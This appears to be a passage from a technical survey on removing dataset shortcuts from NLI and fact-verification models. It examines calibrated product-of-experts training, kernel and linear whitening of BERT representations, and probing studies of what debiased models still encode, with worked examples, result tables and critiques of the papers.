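With Dirichlet calibration, the product of experts recovers almost all the accuracy it otherwise loses on MNLI and gains 3.9 points on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric. Both gains are large compared with the variation between runs. The 2.6-point gain on HANS is less certain because it is smaller than the uncalibrated product's standard deviation.

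DRiFt is mathematically the same as the product, but without correction it scored 66.5% on HANS and 81.8% on MNLI, 1.6 and 1.0 points lower than the product. Chance or implementation details can evidently produce differences of that size. DRiFt also improved with Dirichlet calibration, to 69.8% on HANS and 83.6% on MNLI.

Better calibration may not fully explain these gains. Dirichlet calibration can change the bias-only model's predicted labels, and Xiong and colleagues found that it made every bias-only model in their experiments more accurate as well as better calibrated. Temperature scaling tests the effect of calibration alone because it leaves accuracy unchanged. It raised product-of-experts scores by 1.0 point on HANS, 1.1 on MNLI, and 1.3 and 0.5 on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric. Only the MNLI gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

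Label frequencies may also affect the results on FEVER. A calibrated bias-only model reflects how common each label is in the training data, so dividing by its probabilities removes those frequencies from the main model. FEVER's development data have a different label distribution from its training data, and Xiong et al. give this as the reason Dirichlet calibration sometimes beats ordinary training there. The same effect could explain some of the gain on FEVER-Symmetric, where both labels are equally common.

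Xiong and colleagues ran two further experiments that varied the quality of the bias-only probabilities more finely. In one, they saved the Dirichlet correction at several points during fitting and trained a main model with each version. Accuracy on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric fell as the calibration error rose, as the theorem predicts, although the saved versions may also have differed in accuracy.

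In the other experiment, they set the temperature by hand to values from 0.7 to 1.5, and the main model's accuracy on MNLI improved as the temperature rose. This agrees with the theorem on in-distribution accuracy but is weak evidence about calibration. A high enough temperature makes the bias-only probabilities uniform, which turns the product into ordinary training. Accuracy on MNLI should therefore recover even if the temperature moves the probabilities further from the true ones. The result with Dirichlet calibration is stronger evidence because accuracy on the challenge sets rose at the same time.

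### Where calibration helped less

The hypothesis-only model already had the smallest calibration error, and correcting it changed little. Xiong et al. tested the main model on two hard subsets of MNLI, one of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong and one of examples that contradict word patterns typical of a label. Adding Dirichlet calibration to the product left accuracy at 79.4% on the classifier-based subset. Accuracy on the pattern-based subset rose from 76.8% to 77.6%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of more than two points. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.2% to 82.7%. This loss is consistent with the theorem, because the bias-only model was underconfident and the correction made it more confident.

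The weak learner was overconfident, and calibrating it raised the product's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS. MNLI accuracy was still almost two points below ordinary training. Calibration cannot fully close this gap because it changes the weak learner's confidence, not what it has learned. A weak learner that solved every example by valid means and gave each correct answer a probability of 1 would be perfectly calibrated, but the main model would have nothing left to learn.

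Calibrating the bias-only model does not fix the problem when the independence assumption fails. On Clark and colleagues' "Dependent" data, the main model over-corrects even if the bias-only probabilities are right on average.

Among the training methods, the learned mixin is the clearest exception to the gains from calibrating the bias-only model. Its accuracy on HANS fell from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration, though the drop is within the variation between runs. Xiong and colleagues explain that their theory doesn't cover this method because its gate is trainable, so correct probabilities are not necessarily the best input for it. The gate in effect sets a temperature of 1/g(x) for each example, so it can undo an earlier correction. Calibration did raise the learned mixin's average scores on FEVER-Symmetric and on the pattern-based hard subset,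 the latter from 78.2% to 83.2%.

Calibration also gave inconsistent improvements in image classification. Xiong et al. suggest that this is because people rarely dispute whether a picture shows a bird or an elephant, whereas the line between "entailment" and "neutral" is often debatable. If so, the evidence apart from the shortcut is more certain for images, and only a larger calibration error would outweigh it. This explanation fits their theorem but is hard to test, because α describes an ideal predictor that nobody can observe directly.

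## Kernel whitening: removing correlations from sentence representations

A bias-only model can miss a shortcut, learn valid features along with it, or give wrong probabilities. In *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) debias BERT without such a model and without having to identify the shortcut. They change the sentence representation that BERT passes to its classifier, aiming to make the representation's features independent of one another. They reason that a shortcut misleads a model because it correlates with the features that determine the label, so breaking those correlations should make the shortcut useless.

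### Whitening two correlated features

Whitening transforms features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose a content feature c and a shortcut feature s each take the values +1 and −1 equally often and agree in 90% of examples. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so the covariance matrix Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it.

A matrix W whitens these features if W·Σ·Wᵀ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The symmetric solution is Σ^(−1/2), with 1.49 on the diagonal and −0.75 off it. The new features are

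z_1 = 1.49·c − 0.75·s

z_2 = 1.49·s − 0.75·c

Whitening subtracts part of s from c and part of c from s. Before whitening, the data vary much more along the direction in which c and s rise together (variance 1.8) than along the direction in which one rises as the other falls (variance 0.2). Whitening divides the data along each direction by the square root of the variance, which shrinks the first direction and stretches the second. An ordinary example with c = s = 1 moves to (0.75, 0.75), while a rare counterexample with c = 1 and s = −1 moves to (2.24, −2.24), three times as far from the centre.

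Rotating whitened features leaves them white, so there are many whitening matrices. The most common version, PCA whitening, uses the two directions as the new features. BERT's sentence representation has 768 features, so the same calculation uses a 768-by-768 covariance matrix.

### Isotropy and sentence similarity

A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads out equally in all directions. Vectors from pretrained language models are usually not isotropic. *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that word vectors from such a model have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. If almost all vectors point the same way, the angle between two of them is a poor measure of how similar their meanings are.

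*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) addresses this with BERT-flow, which leaves BERT unchanged and trains an extra network on top of it. This network, a normalising flow, is invertible and learns to map the sentence vectors to a standard Gaussian distribution, which is isotropic. If f turns a Gaussian vector u into a sentence vector x, training maximises

log p(x) = log p_U(f⁻¹(x)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

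Neither term needs labels. The first rewards the network for moving sentence vectors towards the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is highest, and the second prevents it from squeezing them all into one point.

Su and colleagues found that multiplying by a single matrix works about as well as BERT-flow. Their method, BERT-whitening, subtracts the mean vector and applies PCA whitening. It can also shorten the vectors by keeping only the directions with the most variance. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the rank correlation with the reference ratings was 59.0 for plain BERT, 70.7 for BERT-flow and 71.3 for BERT-whitening. Keeping 256 of the 768 dimensions gave 71.4.

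These experiments compared sentences without training a classifier for a labelled task. During fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues apply both methods to the input vector of BERT's classifier, then add their own nonlinear method.

### Does decorrelation remove a shortcut?

Gao and colleagues divide the features of a representation into those that determine the label, X_L, and the rest, X_P. They argue that the way people build datasets correlates the two groups, so X_P increases a model's confidence in certain labels. The groups would be independent in an isotropic representation, and the prediction would depend on X_L alone.

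The exact form of Bayes' rule is

P(Y | X_L, X_P) = P(Y | X_L) · P(X_P | X_L, Y) / P(X_P | X_L)

X_P has no influence only if the two probabilities in the fraction are equal, which requires X_P to be independent of the label given X_L. Gao and colleagues leave the label Y out of the numerator. Their derivation therefore covers a shortcut that predicts the label only through its correlation with X_L, but not one that still helps predict the label once X_L is known.

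A feature can predict the label even when it is uncorrelated with the other features. Suppose half of all sentence pairs contain a content cue and, independently, half have high word overlap. Entailments make up 95% of the pairs with both features, 55% of those with only the content cue, 45% of those with only overlap, and 5% of those with neither. Whitening would only rescale these features. Because 70% of the high-overlap pairs are entailments, compared with 30% of the others, a model would still learn to use overlap. Isotropy is also weaker than independence, except for special distributions such as the Gaussian.

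Whitening does better in the earlier example if the content feature c always equals the label. In a linear classifier whose weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent gives each feature a weight proportional to the average of its product with the label. Without whitening, this average is 1 for c and 0.8 for s. After whitening, it is 0.89 for z_1 and 0.45 for z_2. Converted back to the original features, these weights are 1 for c and 0 for s, so the first step ignores the shortcut.

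This depends on c predicting the label perfectly. Suppose instead that c has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, s has a correlation of 0.8, and the two are independent given the label, as the product of experts assumes. The correlation between c and s is then 0.48. The first step gives the shortcut 1.33 times the weight of the content feature without whitening, and 2.37 times with it. Whitening favours whichever feature best predicts the label after allowing for the others, which can be the shortcut.

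Linear whitening also leaves the shortcut available. In the example, s = 0.45·z_1 + 0.89·z_2, so a linear classifier can recover s exactly. More generally, if the whitening matrix is invertible, every classifier on the original features has an equivalent on the whitened features. Whitening can only change which of these classifiers training finds.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain one way in which it does. Training often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Expressed in whitened features, with v_k the weight on direction k and λ_k that direction's original variance, the penalty is

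v_1²/λ_1 + v_2²/λ_2 + …

Weights on low-variance directions are therefore penalised more. In the two-feature example, the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, so the penalty on a weight for the difference between c and s is nine times the penalty on an equal weight for their sum. A classifier that uses only c needs both directions, but the penalty pushes it towards the sum, which relies on the shortcut as much as on c. Penalising the whitened weights directly removes this bias. Holstege and colleagues show that an unpenalised linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data is also biased towards high-variance directions.

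They also prove a result for artificial data with a content feature, a shortcut feature and many noise features. After whitening, the scale of the shortcut no longer matters, but the amount of noise does. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of examples and the noise in both features has a variance of 0.01, their formula gives the shortcut about 2% of the content feature's weight, after adjusting for scale. With a noise variance of 1, the share is 59%. Whitening thus works best when the representation already contains a clear signal for the right answer.

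### From linear whitening to a kernel

Correlation measures only linear relations. For example, if a number u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, u and u² have zero correlation, although u determines u² completely. Linear whitening would leave this dependence in place, so Gao and colleagues use a kernel to capture nonlinear relations.

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two examples and equals the inner product of two longer vectors, φ(x) and φ(x′). These longer vectors contain nonlinear functions of the original features, so a linear operation on them can act on nonlinear relations in the original data. Gao and colleagues use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

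k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2h²))

The kernel equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width h. The longer vectors it corresponds to have infinitely many entries, so they can't be computed directly. The matrix of similarities between all pairs of examples can be used instead, but for MNLI's 393,000 training examples it would have about 154 billion entries.

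The Nyström method approximates the longer vectors using a small number m of reference examples, known as landmarks. Let G be the m-by-m matrix of similarities between the landmarks, and let g(x) be the row of similarities between an example x and each landmark. The approximation is

φ(x) = g(x)·G^(−1/2)

The inverse square root is chosen so that inner products reproduce the kernel. The similarity rows of the landmarks form the matrix G. Multiplying G by G^(−1/2) gives G^(1/2), whose rows have inner products G^(1/2)·G^(1/2) = G. For two other examples x and x′, the inner product is g(x)·G^(−1)·g(x′)ᵀ, which is close to k(x, x′) if the landmarks cover the data well.

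Equations 13 and 14 of the paper use this negative exponent, but equation 10 has +1/2. With the positive exponent, the inner products between landmarks would form G³ instead of G, so equation 10 is probably a misprint. The published algorithm refers to both equations 10 and 14.

Even with the right exponent, the map does not whiten the features. Suppose two landmarks have a similarity of 0.8, so that G has the same entries as Σ in the earlier example. The map gives them the features (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). These vectors correctly have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8. But across the landmarks, the product of the two features averages 0.4, whereas whitening requires 0. The square of each feature averages 0.5. In general, the matrix of average products is G/m, and making it proportional to the identity would require replacing G^(−1/2) with G^(−1).

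Gao and colleagues write that the kernel map is only a preparatory step, and that a linear transformation then normalises the distribution. Their algorithm has no separate step for this transformation. It computes weights for the training examples directly after the kernel map, so those weights have to remove the correlations.

### Stored features

BERT trains on small batches, in this case of 32 examples, and 32 landmarks describe a dataset poorly. Gao and colleagues therefore keep a set of stored vectors from earlier batches and use them as extra landmarks. With 32 stored vectors, G is 64 by 64 and each example gets 64 features, the smaller of the two sizes in the main results. After each step, they update the stored vectors with the vectors of the current batch:

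stored ← α·stored + (1 − α)·current

This averages vectors from unrelated examples. If α is 0.9 and BERT barely changes, the variance of each stored vector around the overall mean is only about 5% of a single example's. The stored vectors are then stable but nearly alike, so they add little variety as landmarks. A smaller α keeps them more varied but gives older examples less weight. The paper does not report the values of α.

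The landmarks in the formula also include the current batch, so the features of its 32 examples are the first 32 rows of G^(1/2). The largest feature of the fifth example is usually the fifth, because every example is most similar to itself. An example's position in a shuffled batch is unrelated to its label, so many of these features would mean something different in every batch. The features that correspond to stored vectors have a more stable meaning. The paper does not explain how the released code handles this, or which landmarks it uses for test examples.

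### Weighting examples to make features independent

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion measures any dependence between two variables, linear or not. It sums the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of one variable and nonlinear functions of the other. With a suitable kernel, the result is zero only if the variables are independent.

Gao and colleagues use this criterion to choose a weight w_n for every example in the batch. They look for the weights that minimise the squared covariances between the features of the weighted examples. The training loss is then

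L = Σ_n w_n · cross-entropy(classifier(φ(x_n)), y_n)

Weighting the examples can remove a correlation that a change of coordinates only rearranges. In the two-feature example, c = s in 90 of 100 examples. Giving each of those 90 a weight of 0.56 and each of the other 10 a weight of 5 makes the total weight of the two groups equal, so c and s become uncorrelated. Each of the 10 then counts nine times as much as each of the 90. Inverse reweighting with an accurate bias-only model produces the same ratio, but here the weights are computed from the features without using the labels.

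The printed formula would not fully remove the correlation between c and s. It multiplies both features by the weight before taking their covariance, so each weight is squared. A weight ratio of three to one is already enough to bring this covariance to zero, but c and s still have a correlation of 0.5 in the weighted training data.

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) had already used nearly the same scheme for images. Its method, StableNet, also stores features from earlier batches and learns example weights that reduce the dependence between features. It replaces the full independence criterion, which takes a lot of computation for large batches, with the covariances between a few random cosine functions of each feature. StableNet requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to the number of examples. The formula in *Kernel-Whitening*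 has no such condition. Without one, setting every weight to zero would remove all covariance and all training signal, so the code presumably restricts the weights.

Without labels for the features, neither method can distinguish correlations between content and shortcuts from correlations between useful features. The StableNet paper calls decorrelating everything a conservative solution. A batch has only 32 weights, but 64 features form 2,016 pairs, so the weights can only partially decorrelate them. They will mostly reduce the largest covariances, whether or not these involve a shortcut.

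### Results on eight test sets

Gao and colleagues trained BERT-base for five passes through each dataset and averaged the results over four random seeds. The number after each whitening method's name is how many features the classifier receives. All figures are accuracies in per cent. The figures for ordinary BERT and MoCaD, the calibrated version of product-of-experts training, come from earlier papers.

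| Test | Ordinary BERT | MoCaD | BERT-flow | BERT-whitening, 64 | BERT-whitening, 384 | Kernel whitening, 64 | Kernel whitening, 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS | 61.1 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| FEVER | 85.4 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.2 |
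| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Quora | 91.0 | – | – | 87.5 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 87.6 |
| PAWS duplicates | 96.9 | – | – | 82.5 | 75.3 | 91.2 | 72.7 |
| PAWS non-duplicates | 9.8 | – | – | 34.7 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 43.2 |

Kernel whitening raises accuracy by up to 9.8 points on HANS and by 11.0 and 7.2 points on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, while accuracy on MNLI and FEVER stays level or rises. The FEVER-Symmetric gains are the most convincing because over-correction cannot produce them. Over-correction could explain part of the gain on HANS, where the paper reports only the overall score, not separate accuracies for entailments and non-entailments.

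According to the paper, the method is the best on seven of the eight benchmarks, all except PAWS non-duplicates. This count leaves out ordinary BERT, which does better on Quora Question Pairs and PAWS duplicates. It also uses the better of the method's two sizes for each benchmark. The 64-feature version does better on MNLI, Quora and PAWS duplicates, and the 384-feature version does better on HANS, FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric. A user has to choose one size, and the choice matters a lot on Quora and PAWS.

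The lead over MoCaD is small, at 0.2 points on HANS and 0.3 and 1.2 points on FEVER-Symmetric. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, MoCaD's standard deviation on HANS was 1.5 points. Gao and colleagues report no standard deviations for their method.

The table understates how well MoCaD can do on MNLI, because the 82.3% comes from the version with a weak learner. With the word-overlap model, MoCaD scored 84.1% on MNLI and the same 70.7% on HANS, which matches kernel whitening on both. The weak learner is the fairer comparison in one respect, because it does not require anyone to identify the shortcut. But the FEVER figures in the same column come from a bias-only model that uses the claim, so the column mixes results obtained with and without knowledge of the shortcut.

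The paraphrase results also need care, because the paper compares accuracies with results for two competing methods that Utama and colleagues published as F1 scores. One of these F1 scores, 69.4, is higher than kernel whitening's accuracy of 43.2% on PAWS non-duplicates, but so is the learned mixin's accuracy of 51.7%.

The bell-curve calculation from the earlier PAWS results suggests that kernel whitening works better with 64 features than with 384. By this calculation, the scores of duplicates and non-duplicates are 0.57 standard deviations apart for ordinary BERT, 0.90 for kernel whitening with 64 features, and 0.43 with 384. The 384-feature version's 43.2% accuracy on non-duplicates therefore looks like a shift in threshold, since its accuracy on duplicates falls by 24 points. With 64 features, BERT seems to distinguish the two kinds of pair better than before, which none of the bias-only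 methods in Utama and colleagues' comparison achieved. Linear whitening with 64 features shows no such improvement, with a separation of 0.54 standard deviations.

### Which part of the method produces the gain?

Kernel whitening differs from ordinary fine-tuning in at least four ways: it reduces the number of features, applies a kernel, weights the examples, and rescales the features, which alters the path of training. The paper varies the number of features but does not test the other three changes separately.

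The comparison with BERT-whitening, which is linear, suggests that the kernel and the example weights together add little on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, though they may explain the better result on PAWS. Linear whitening alone reaches 69.9% or 70.4% on HANS, depending on the number of features, and accounts for at least nine-tenths of the gain in both cases. On the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, it scores slightly higher than kernel whitening at 64 features and slightly lower at 384. Kernel whitening leads by two points only on the second version, at 384 features.

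If linear whitening produces most of the gain even though a linear classifier could undo it, the gain must come from the discarded directions, the path of training, or some difference in the experimental setup. Linear whitening removes information only when it reduces the number of features. Su and colleagues' procedure keeps the directions with the most variance. In the two-feature example, keeping only one direction would preserve the sum of c and s and discard their difference. All counterexamples would then be mapped to zero, and no classifier could get them right. For BERT, 64 directions may well be enough to avoid this, but the example gives no reason to expect that discarding low-variance directions helps against shortcuts.

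Reducing the number of dimensions may also prevent a loss of classification accuracy. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) whitened the sentence vectors of eight models without removing any dimensions, then trained simple classifiers on them. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell for every model, from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. They reached the same conclusion with five different whitening matrices.

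LLaMA's accuracy fell most, by about 29 points, on two datasets with about 3,800 and 6,000 examples, not far from the model's number of dimensions. Holstege and colleagues explain that when there are about as many dimensions as examples, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening stretches these until the classifier can use their noise to fit the training labels. Keeping only 64 directions avoids that. Forooghi and colleagues tested ordinary accuracy with frozen models, so their results do not contradict a gain on HANS, but they show that whitening by itself can harm a classifier.

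Whitening may also work against the training objective. Mickus and Attieh (2024) prove in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that representations cannot be both isotropic and tightly clustered, while a linear classifier works best when all examples with the same label collapse into one point. They then optimised sentence vectors directly to classify SNLI pairs. During training, the vectors became more clustered and less isotropic, with a correlation of −0.88 between the two measures.

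The conflict is less severe than it sounds, because a whitened representation can still separate two labels perfectly along one of its 64 directions. Every direction has the same variance, though, so the label cannot dominate the representation. This could make a model less confident, which is often useful on challenge sets, but Gao and colleagues do not report confidence or calibration.

Example weights could contribute too. StableNet uses them without changing the features the classifier receives, and raised accuracy on NICO, a set of photographs with unusual combinations of objects and backgrounds, from 51.7% to 59.8%. In that experiment, removing only linear dependence worked less well than removing nonlinear dependence, and storing features from earlier batches made the results more stable. Setting all weights to 1 while keeping the kernel map would test how much the weights contribute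 to kernel whitening.

Some of the gain may not come from whitening. Gao and colleagues trained for five passes and evaluated their two best checkpoints, but they took the results for ordinary BERT from earlier work, and longer training alone can raise accuracy on HANS. Baselines also differ between research groups. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports 54.4% on HANS for ordinary BERT-base, with a standard deviation of 2.6, almost seven points below the baseline here. Gains of ten points are too large to dismiss on these grounds, but a comparison with an ordinary BERT trained in the same way, or with a BERT that has an ordinary 64-feature layer before the classifier, would give a better estimate of their size.

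Gao and colleagues also tracked the covariance between features over 50,000 training steps. All three normalisation methods reduced it, and kernel whitening ended with the lowest. This confirms that kernel whitening changes the features as intended, but it does not connect the lower covariance to the shortcut, because they did not measure how strongly any feature was related to word overlap or to the wording of the claim.

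### Training time

Gao and colleagues measured the time for one pass through the training data, with ordinary fine-tuning set to 100.

| Method | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 100 | 100 |
| Kernel whitening | 138 | 134 |
| BERT-whitening | 146 | 139 |
| BERT-flow | 198 | 190 |
| MoCaD | 264 | 227 |

Kernel whitening adds 34% to 38% to the training time, and MoCaD adds 127% to 164%. The added time is therefore about a quarter of MoCaD's, not a sixth as the paper states. Kernel whitening is faster than linear whitening because it decomposes a smaller matrix, 64 by 64 instead of 64 by 768. Its speed advantage would be smaller over methods whose bias-only models train quickly, such as Clark and colleagues' linear classifier with five overlap features.

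BERT-flow is slower and less accurate than both whitening methods. Gao and colleagues suggest the flow network needs more data and different settings. BERT-flow's results on sentence similarity are also mixed. *TSDAE* (2021) reproduced the published scores, but *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites one comparison in which BERT-flow did worse than averaging BERT's vectors, and another in which each pass took 4.2 times longer.

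After training, product-of-experts discards the bias-only model and leaves an ordinary BERT. Kernel whitening still needs the kernel map and a set of landmarks to make predictions, because its classifier learned from transformed features.

### Later tests

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) used kernel whitening in a study of knowledge distillation from debiased teachers to smaller models. They trained BERT and T5 models of five sizes, with BERT ranging from two to 24 layers, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Their test sets included HANS and PAWS.

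In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on how well debiasing survives distillation, kernel whitening and the product of experts with a weak learner were particularly sensitive to model size and random seed. Because the experiments concern distillation and the results of individual methods are given only as charts, this finding does not directly replicate the scores above. But sensitivity to the seed is a reason to distrust small differences between averages of four runs, such as the one between kernel whitening and MoCaD.

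Holstege and colleagues tested linear whitening on a classifier trained on top of a fine-tuned model, which separates whitening's effect on the classifier from any effect on BERT's weights. They used shrinkage, a statistical correction that keeps whitening from stretching low-variance directions too far. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, with groups defined by the label and whether the shortcut is present.

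On the Waterbirds photographs, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. On MNLI, where negation words were the shortcut, it made no significant difference with BERT, and the result was similar with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model. Adding whitening to three existing debiasing methods produced only one significant change in worst-group accuracy on MNLI, a loss of 0.8 points with one of the methods.

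After whitening, the MNLI classifier relied less on the high-variance directions of BERT's representation, as the theory predicts, but its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be one of the dominant features, and that a model may need it to recognise entailment. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they kept BERT fixed and tested a different shortcut, so whitening during fine-tuning could still help with word overlap. If it does, the benefit probably comes from how BERT's weights adapt to the whitened features, which neither study measured.

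## What debiased models still encode

A model can stop relying on a shortcut while its sentence representation still encodes whether the shortcut is present. Challenge sets cannot detect this because they measure only the model's answers. Kernel whitening is designed to change the representation by making its features independent. Methods that use a bias-only model, such as product-of-experts, change only the training loss, which does not require BERT to discard information about word overlap or negation. Any such information that remains could affect other tasks that reuse the representation.

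### Probing and description length

Probing trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property from a model's representations. The model's weights stay frozen, so the probe can use only what the representations already contain. For example, researchers test whether BERT encodes negation by training a probe on its representations of many sentence pairs to predict whether each hypothesis contains a word such as "not".

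A probe's accuracy can mislead, because with enough data the probe can learn a property that the representation does little to reveal. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained two probes on representations from ELMo, an older language model. One predicted each word's part of speech, and the other predicted a tag assigned at random to each word type. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe for random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% compared with 93.7%.

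Their alternative counts the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits a first block of labels at the full cost of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. If t_i is the number of labels sent after i blocks and p_i is the probe trained on them, the total is

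L_online = t_1·log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1))

The code is short when the probe learns the property from few examples. For ELMo's lowest layer, the code was 173,000 bits long for parts of speech and 302,000 for the random tags, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, turn this into a ratio called compression:

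C = n·log₂ K / L_online

Here n is the number of labels. A probe that learns nothing gives C = 1, and a higher value means that the property is easier to extract from the representation. The first 2% of the labels are sent uncompressed, so a probe that predicted all the remaining labels perfectly would give C = 50.

### Stronger debiasing, more extractable shortcuts

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, with and without debiasing, then removed the classifier and trained linear probes on the sentence representation. One probe predicts whether the hypothesis or claim contains any of 27 negative words. For SNLI and MNLI, a second probe predicts whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, and a third predicts whether the hypothesis is a contiguous sequence of words from the premise. Each probing dataset has equal numbers of examples with and without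 the shortcut being probed.

They reimplemented debiased focal loss, product of experts and confidence regularisation in one codebase and trained every model with five random seeds. The bias-only model was TinyBERT, a BERT trained on a small sample, or a classifier that used known shortcuts. The table gives the MNLI results. The HANS columns show accuracy in per cent on non-entailments only, for the rule that matches each probe.

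| Training | Bias-only model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Sequence, compression | Sequence, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained BERT) | – | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary | – | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Focal loss, joint | overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Product, joint | overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | small sample | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
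| Focal loss | small sample | 4.1 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Focal loss, joint | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| Product | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Product, joint | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes both shortcuts easier to extract than they are in pretrained BERT, and every debiasing method makes them easier still. The overlap probing set has 18,542 training labels, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and 4.9 to about 3,800. Accuracy shows little of this difference, since the probe is right on 88.8% of examples for ordinary BERT and 93.0% for the model with the highest compression.

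Negation shows the same pattern, with smaller differences on MNLI and FEVER. Compression rises from 3.5 to between 4.4 and 5.2 on SNLI, but only from 2.4 to at most 2.9 on MNLI and from 3.0 to at most 3.3 on FEVER. The clearest exceptions are on SNLI, where confidence regularisation lowers the compression for word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and one focal-loss model lowers it to 4.1. Both models still improve on HANS non-entailments, from 48.4% to 62.0% and 55.7% respectively.

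The increase is fairly specific to the shortcuts. Mendelson and Belinkov also probed the MNLI models for nine general linguistic properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is plural. Compression for tense averaged 2.52 in the debiased models, compared with 2.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.05 in pretrained BERT. For most of the other properties, the difference between debiased and ordinarily fine-tuned models was as small.

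The evidence that extractability rises with robustness is weaker. Across the debiased models, compression and out-of-distribution gain are positively correlated in six of seven comparisons, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception is negation on MNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level. Mendelson and Belinkov ran a better test by varying one method alone. When they raised the focal-loss exponent γ from 1 to 4 on MNLI, with a weak learner as the bias-only model, both overlap shortcuts became easier to extract.

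Over-correction could produce this result. A model that avoids "entailment" whenever the words overlap has to detect the overlap, and it also scores well on HANS non-entailments, the only HANS pairs in these comparisons. A higher γ makes over-correction more likely. In the earlier group with 90% entailments, the ideal main model's probability for entailment falls from 0.49 at γ = 1 to 0.001 at γ = 4, where its prediction depends on the shortcut more than at any lower γ, but in the opposite direction. Accuracy on HANS entailments would help show how much of the trend comes from over-correction.

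### Does a model need to detect the shortcut?

Joshi and colleagues explain Mendelson and Belinkov's finding by distinguishing irrelevant features from those that even an ideal model needs. For example, a model that understands "not good" has to represent "not", so a probe can find "not" in the model's representations. To estimate how often the correct label depends on a feature, Joshi and colleagues replaced the feature in 20 examples and labelled the results by hand. The label changed in about 80% of cases for negation and 70% for word overlap, but never for "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, an artificial shortcut they had added to MNLI.

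One experiment erased features from RoBERTa-large by repeatedly finding a direction in the representation that predicts the feature and removing it. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was largely gone, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had dropped sharply. Erasing punctuation had little effect on accuracy. These results support the view that the model uses overlap, or something inseparable from it, to get these pairs right.

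But necessity does not fully explain what the bias-only methods do. Joshi and colleagues also measured compression for both features after different kinds of training.

| Training of RoBERTa-large | Word overlap | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Balancing the data made the punctuation shortcut much harder to extract. Product-of-experts lowered its compression only slightly, and focal loss did not lower it at all, even though no correct answer depends on the punctuation. These two methods therefore seem to leave a shortcut in the representation whether or not the task requires it.

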